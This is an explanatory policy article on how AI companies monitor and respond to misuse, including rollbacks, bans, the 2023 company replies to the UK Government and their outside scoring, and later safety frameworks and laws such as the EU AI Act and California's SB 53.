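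A rollback redirects users' requests to an older version of the model. The provider must still have that version ready, with enough computing power to serve everyone, and it must lack the weakness that people are exploiting. If the same jailbreak works on both versions, the provider has to add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Withdrawal is technically simpler but more disruptive.

The government leaves the main decisions to each company. It suggests that companies decide in advance who must approve a rollback or withdrawal, what kinds of misuse would justify it and how quickly it should happen. Otherwise staff might spend the first hours of a crisis arguing over who can switch off a profitable product. The government also recommends periodic dry runs. A realistic dry run would test the people as well as the software, for example by timing how long it takes to reach the person who can approve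 the change.

Users need to know beforehand that they may lose access to a model, particularly where safety depends on it. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages needs another way to sort them. When a developer retires a model routinely, customers have time to prepare. OpenAI, for example, has told the remaining API users of its GPT-5.5-Cyber model that it will remove the model on 1 February 2027. In an emergency, customers might get no notice.

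Companies can also apply narrower restrictions, to a single request or a single subject. OpenAI sometimes sends a suspicious request to a fallback model to reduce the risk of a cyberattack, which amounts to a rollback for that request. The October 2026 announcement included limits on what ChatGPT will tell any user about past mass attacks, including reconstructions of the events and details of how the attackers obtained their weapons.

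These limits are much less disruptive than withdrawing ChatGPT, but they apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a historian loses access to the same details as a would-be attacker, even when other websites publish them. The limits are also not evidence that OpenAI could act quickly in an emergency. The company announced them more than eight months after Tumbler Ridge and planned to begin introducing them over the following weeks. That may be reasonable for a change that needs careful testing, but the worst cases the UK Government has in mind would probably require a response within hours.

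### Where banned users can go

A company can restrict access only to its own models, which limits all these measures. Stricter identity checks can stop a banned user from returning under another name, but not from going to a competitor. The UK document's advice on restricting access covers telling governments about a dangerous user, but doesn't mention telling other providers. A shared list of banned users might help, but it would also spread one company's mistakes to all the others. Without one, a user can pick the provider with the weakest safeguards, and FAR.AI's tests found very large differences between providers.

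An open-weight model gives a banned user even more freedom, because it needs no account and nobody can recall it. As these models catch up with closed ones, a ban hinders an attacker less. Restricting access can still give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations that secure critical software early access to its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the aim as letting them fix flaws before models with similar abilities became generally available or reached malicious actors. On this view, a delay of a few months is useful even if attackers eventually get an equivalent model, as long as defenders use the time.

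Delay offers less protection against uses for which open models are already good enough, such as making sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,512 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum in a single month. The UK AI Security Institute cites this figure in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, which presents a safety protocol the institute wrote with Thorn, a child safety organisation.

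The protocol is for platforms that host models as well as developers, which fills part of the gap left by the 2023 document's focus on APIs. A hosting platform can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, but it can affect how easily they find and download it. The protocol suggests that hosts monitor for misuse, control access and have a process for responding to problems. For developers, it covers ways to make it harder to produce abuse images by prompting or adapting a model.

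Developers have had trouble checking whether such measures work, because British law prohibits creating or possessing this material even for a test. New legislation will let the government authorise selected organisations to test models under strict conditions. AISI still expects offenders to keep misusing models after release, particularly open-weight models that they run themselves. It also lists reliable detection of abuse material in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem.

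## What AI companies' published policies said about misuse

Most of the schemes described above are recent. In autumn 2023, seven companies told the UK Government how they dealt with misuse, in answers ranging from three words to about a page.

### What the government asked

The companies describe the UK Government's request slightly differently. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the September letter covered seven areas of safety. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) refers to nine, which the company had addressed in a letter of 5 October, and the government also lists nine. The government may have added areas after its first letter or divided the same topics differently. Google DeepMind still covered all nine, combining misuse and vulnerability reporting in one section.

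Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the government's question about misuse. The government noted that knowledgeable users can get round a model's safeguards. It asked how each company monitored for misuse after release, how and how quickly it dealt with problems, and how it measured whether the monitoring worked. OpenAI (2023) and Meta (2023) both answered under the heading "Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse". The government's final heading was "Preventing and monitoring model misuse", which Microsoft and Inflection (2023) also used, as did Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*. The list under that heading includes identity checks, appeals, trusted access, withdrawal of a model and the drawbacks of safeguards for users, none of which the question mentioned.

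A company's failure to mention appeals is weak evidence that it had no appeals process. The companies saw the government's list before publication, but they may have had little time to revise their answers. Leaving out response times is harder to excuse, because the government asked about them directly. None of the seven companies gave a figure in its misuse answer. OpenAI wrote that it was working to reduce its response time but did not say what that time was. No company reported how well its monitoring worked, although Anthropic said that its staff regularly audited its classifiers.

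### How the seven answers compared

The table summarises each company's answer on misuse. Some described relevant measures elsewhere in their replies.

| Company | How it looked for misuse | How it responded | What the answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Classifiers on requests and answers; reports from outsiders | Blocked content; questioned customers about their use; could suspend them | Appeals; how often the filters made mistakes |
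| Anthropic | Classifiers; figures on users who broke its rules; human review of difficult cases | Automated action when users crossed set thresholds; could inform authorities or other AI companies | Which sanctions it used; how long it kept logs |
| Google DeepMind | Automated and human review on Bard; a watch on social media, news and blogs | Blocked content that broke its Prohibited Use Policy | What happened to users who broke the policy |
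| Inflection | Round-the-clock monitoring; "tripwire" alerts for unusual behaviour | On-call safety staff could block users | Appeals; how long it kept logs |
| Meta | Feedback and reports from users | Human review of feedback, which it then used in training | Any active search for misuse |
| Microsoft | Detection of recurring abuse on its Azure OpenAI service | Acted against abuse; tested and adjusted its plans for incidents | What happened to abusive customers |
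| OpenAI | Internal detection; investigations; checks of outside reports | Changed its policies, safety systems and models | Filters, bans and logs |

Amazon and Microsoft differed on whether to store customers' prompts and answers. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers, used classifiers to label each prompt and answer with a type of harm and a level of confidence. Amazon did not store the prompts or answers, and its staff did not review them. It could therefore notice that a customer kept triggering the classifiers, but might have to ask the customer what they were doing. Microsoft stored Azure OpenAI prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers could apply to switch off this monitoring if they met Microsoft's eligibility criteria and promised to keep to specific uses.

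Amazon's choice protects privacy better, but Microsoft's gives investigators some records to review. Neither service would have had logs from months earlier, which the UK Government notes investigators may need in a severe case.

Anthropic went beyond the government's list in one respect, saying it would share information with the authorities or other AI companies about sufficiently concerning violations on other platforms. The government suggested telling the authorities about individual users who might cause grave harm, but telling other companies only about broad patterns of misuse. Anthropic's wording seems to include sharing individual cases with other companies too.

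Meta's whole answer on misuse was "See response above", which referred to its section on vulnerabilities. That section lists ways for other people to report problems, including an email address for reporting violations of the rules for Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. Meta couldn't monitor copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers. It could have looked for misuse of the chatbots and image generator in its own apps, but for these it described only user feedback. Companies that host an open-weight model can also add their own safeguards. Microsoft, for example, had turned on its content filter by default for the Llama 2 models on its platform.

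### How outside reviewers scored the policies

Within days, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published a comparison of six companies' replies, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. It didn't include Inflection, whose reply is dated 30 October, three days after the others came out. A group of 15 researchers scored each company on 42 practices, giving two points if its policy met the practice, one if it might have and none if it didn't. At least two people checked each score.

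Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the available points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. Meta lost points mainly on misuse and on the security of model weights. No company met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse.

The total scores are a poor measure of companies' policies on misuse, because only six of the 42 practices concern it, accounting for 12 of the 84 points. A company with full marks everywhere else and none on misuse would have scored 86%, more than Anthropic. The scale also gives the same 50% to a company that clearly meets half of the practices and to one that might meet all of them. The reviewers were not quite right to write that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, because the figure is a share of points.

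Meta's low score on misuse is hard to interpret because the government wrote the misuse section for models behind an API, and Meta's best-known model was open-weight. The score reflects Meta having less control over how its models were used, but it isn't evidence that Meta was careless with the models it hosted.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described their work as a rapid review and invited criticism. They assessed companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a score could overstate or understate how well a company followed a practice. The reviewers also wrote that companies "should be following" the practices, which is stronger than the government's description of them as a menu.

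The finding on worst cases still seems sound. Google DeepMind mentioned rollbacks only in its section on capability scaling, as something it might recommend for riskier models in future. Microsoft tested its incident response plans, but didn't say whether they included withdrawing a model.

### Whether better answers would have mattered

In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, called monitoring for misuse "nice to have" but doubted that it was much of a defence against existential risks. His main concern is AI that becomes smarter than people and that nobody can control, and a company could stop every malicious user without making this less likely. He gave higher priority to government limits on computing power and capabilities, and to a panel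 of independent actuaries who would estimate how dangerous each company's work was.

Soares is probably right that monitoring users does little to control a superhuman AI, but the government's misuse section had a different purpose. Monitoring can reduce fraud and child abuse images, which do serious harm without threatening humanity. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, detecting that person would also help defend against one of the worst outcomes. How much this is worth depends on how likely one thinks such misuse is compared with a loss of control.

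Matthew Gray, who read the replies more closely for the same article, objected to Google DeepMind's answer to the government's question about monitoring. The company described how it tracked the use of AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures. It reported that over a million people had used the AlphaFold database, potentially saving researchers trillions of dollars. Gray pointed out that this measured AlphaFold's benefits, not whether anyone was using it to find proteins that could cause harm.

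Gray's criticism of the AlphaFold passage seems fair, because counting users does not identify the dangerous ones. However, AlphaFold was only part of Google DeepMind's answer, which also covered Bard and the search for new threats. The company had consulted outside experts about risks when it released the AlphaFold database. Because the database consists of structures the company has already predicted, a user's searches may reveal little about their intentions.

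Gray still rated Google DeepMind's reply well above Microsoft's, partly because it mentioned bioweapons, while Microsoft, he wrote, never brought up biological risks. He was wrong about Microsoft, which had included biosecurity among the dangerous capabilities that outside experts would test new models for.

Soares and Gray both thought that companies' conduct mattered more than their written answers. Gray added that the answers themselves were hard to judge. For example, he asked whether it mattered that one company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported flaws and another offered up to $20,000. *On the UK Summit* takes a more favourable view, arguing that outsiders could now see how responsible each company was and press for better policies or government action.

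These views are compatible, because a published policy can be poor evidence of a company's conduct and still be useful for checking that conduct. But the policy has to be specific. OpenAI never stated its response time, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had been reduced.

### From replies to safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all seven companies were among 16 that agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they would measure and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These risks include misuse by "bad actors", according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The companies agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The UK Government's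 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

A safety framework usually covers only the most dangerous kinds of misuse. In its 2023 reply, OpenAI planned to track cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and models' ability to act autonomously. The list didn't include fraud or harassment, which companies typically handle through their acceptable use policies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's tracked categories, so its ordinary rules now mainly cover political manipulation too.

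Some of those ordinary rules are now more informative than the 2023 replies. Anthropic's June 2026 usage policy lists the sanctions that its earlier answer left out. The company may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts. It also tells users that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules, and it offers a verification programme for the life sciences as well as the one for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* includes monitoring after release and regular updates to its detection methods. However, a company can usually rewrite such promises whenever it likes.

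### What the law now requires

Two laws have made it harder for AI companies to abandon some of their promises about severe risks. One is the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, which singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it.

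California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days.

The table applies these rules and promises to the UK's six practices.

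| Practice | Legal requirement | Promised or left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Find patterns of misuse and respond | EU: assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents. California: report critical incidents | Code signatories promise monitoring after release. Companies choose whether to publish figures on bans and, within privacy law, how long to keep logs |
| Filter requests and answers | No specific duty | The Code gives filters as an example of a safeguard; companies choose |
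| Take further measures against harmful outputs | No specific duty | The Code gives training a model to refuse as an example; companies choose |
| Restrict suspicious users | No specific duty | The Code gives access for vetted users as an example. Companies decide on identity checks, bans and appeals |
| Prepare for worst cases | EU: regulators can make a company restrict or withdraw a model. California: publish how it will respond to critical incidents | The Seoul signatories promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks. Companies decide on rollback and dry runs |
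| Review safeguards and their costs | California: review the framework every year | Code signatories promise to reassess their safeguards. Companies decide whether to measure the costs to users |

Both laws leave companies free to choose most of their methods. A developer in the EU has to reduce the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon, but may decide how far to rely on filters, training or checks on users. Everyday misuse mostly falls outside these rules, although other laws may cover it. For example, a user describing a planned shooting to a chatbot would not normally count as a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53. That term covers events such as catastrophic harm, or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. SB 53 would therefore probably not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

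These rules resemble the UK's list, but it is hard to attribute any later measure against misuse to that list because there were many other possible sources. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the American voluntary commitments and Anthropic's first safety framework also came before the British document. When the UK Government announced the Seoul commitments, it described them as building on agreements at Bletchley Park, the American commitments and a G7 code of conduct.

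The UK does not appear to have made any of the six practices a general legal duty for AI developers. In July 2024 a new government said it would seek to place legal requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but it does not seem to have passed such a law. The UK has passed narrower laws, for instance on AI-generated images of child abuse.

Companies also choose whether to let the UK AI Security Institute test their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw the decision as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.
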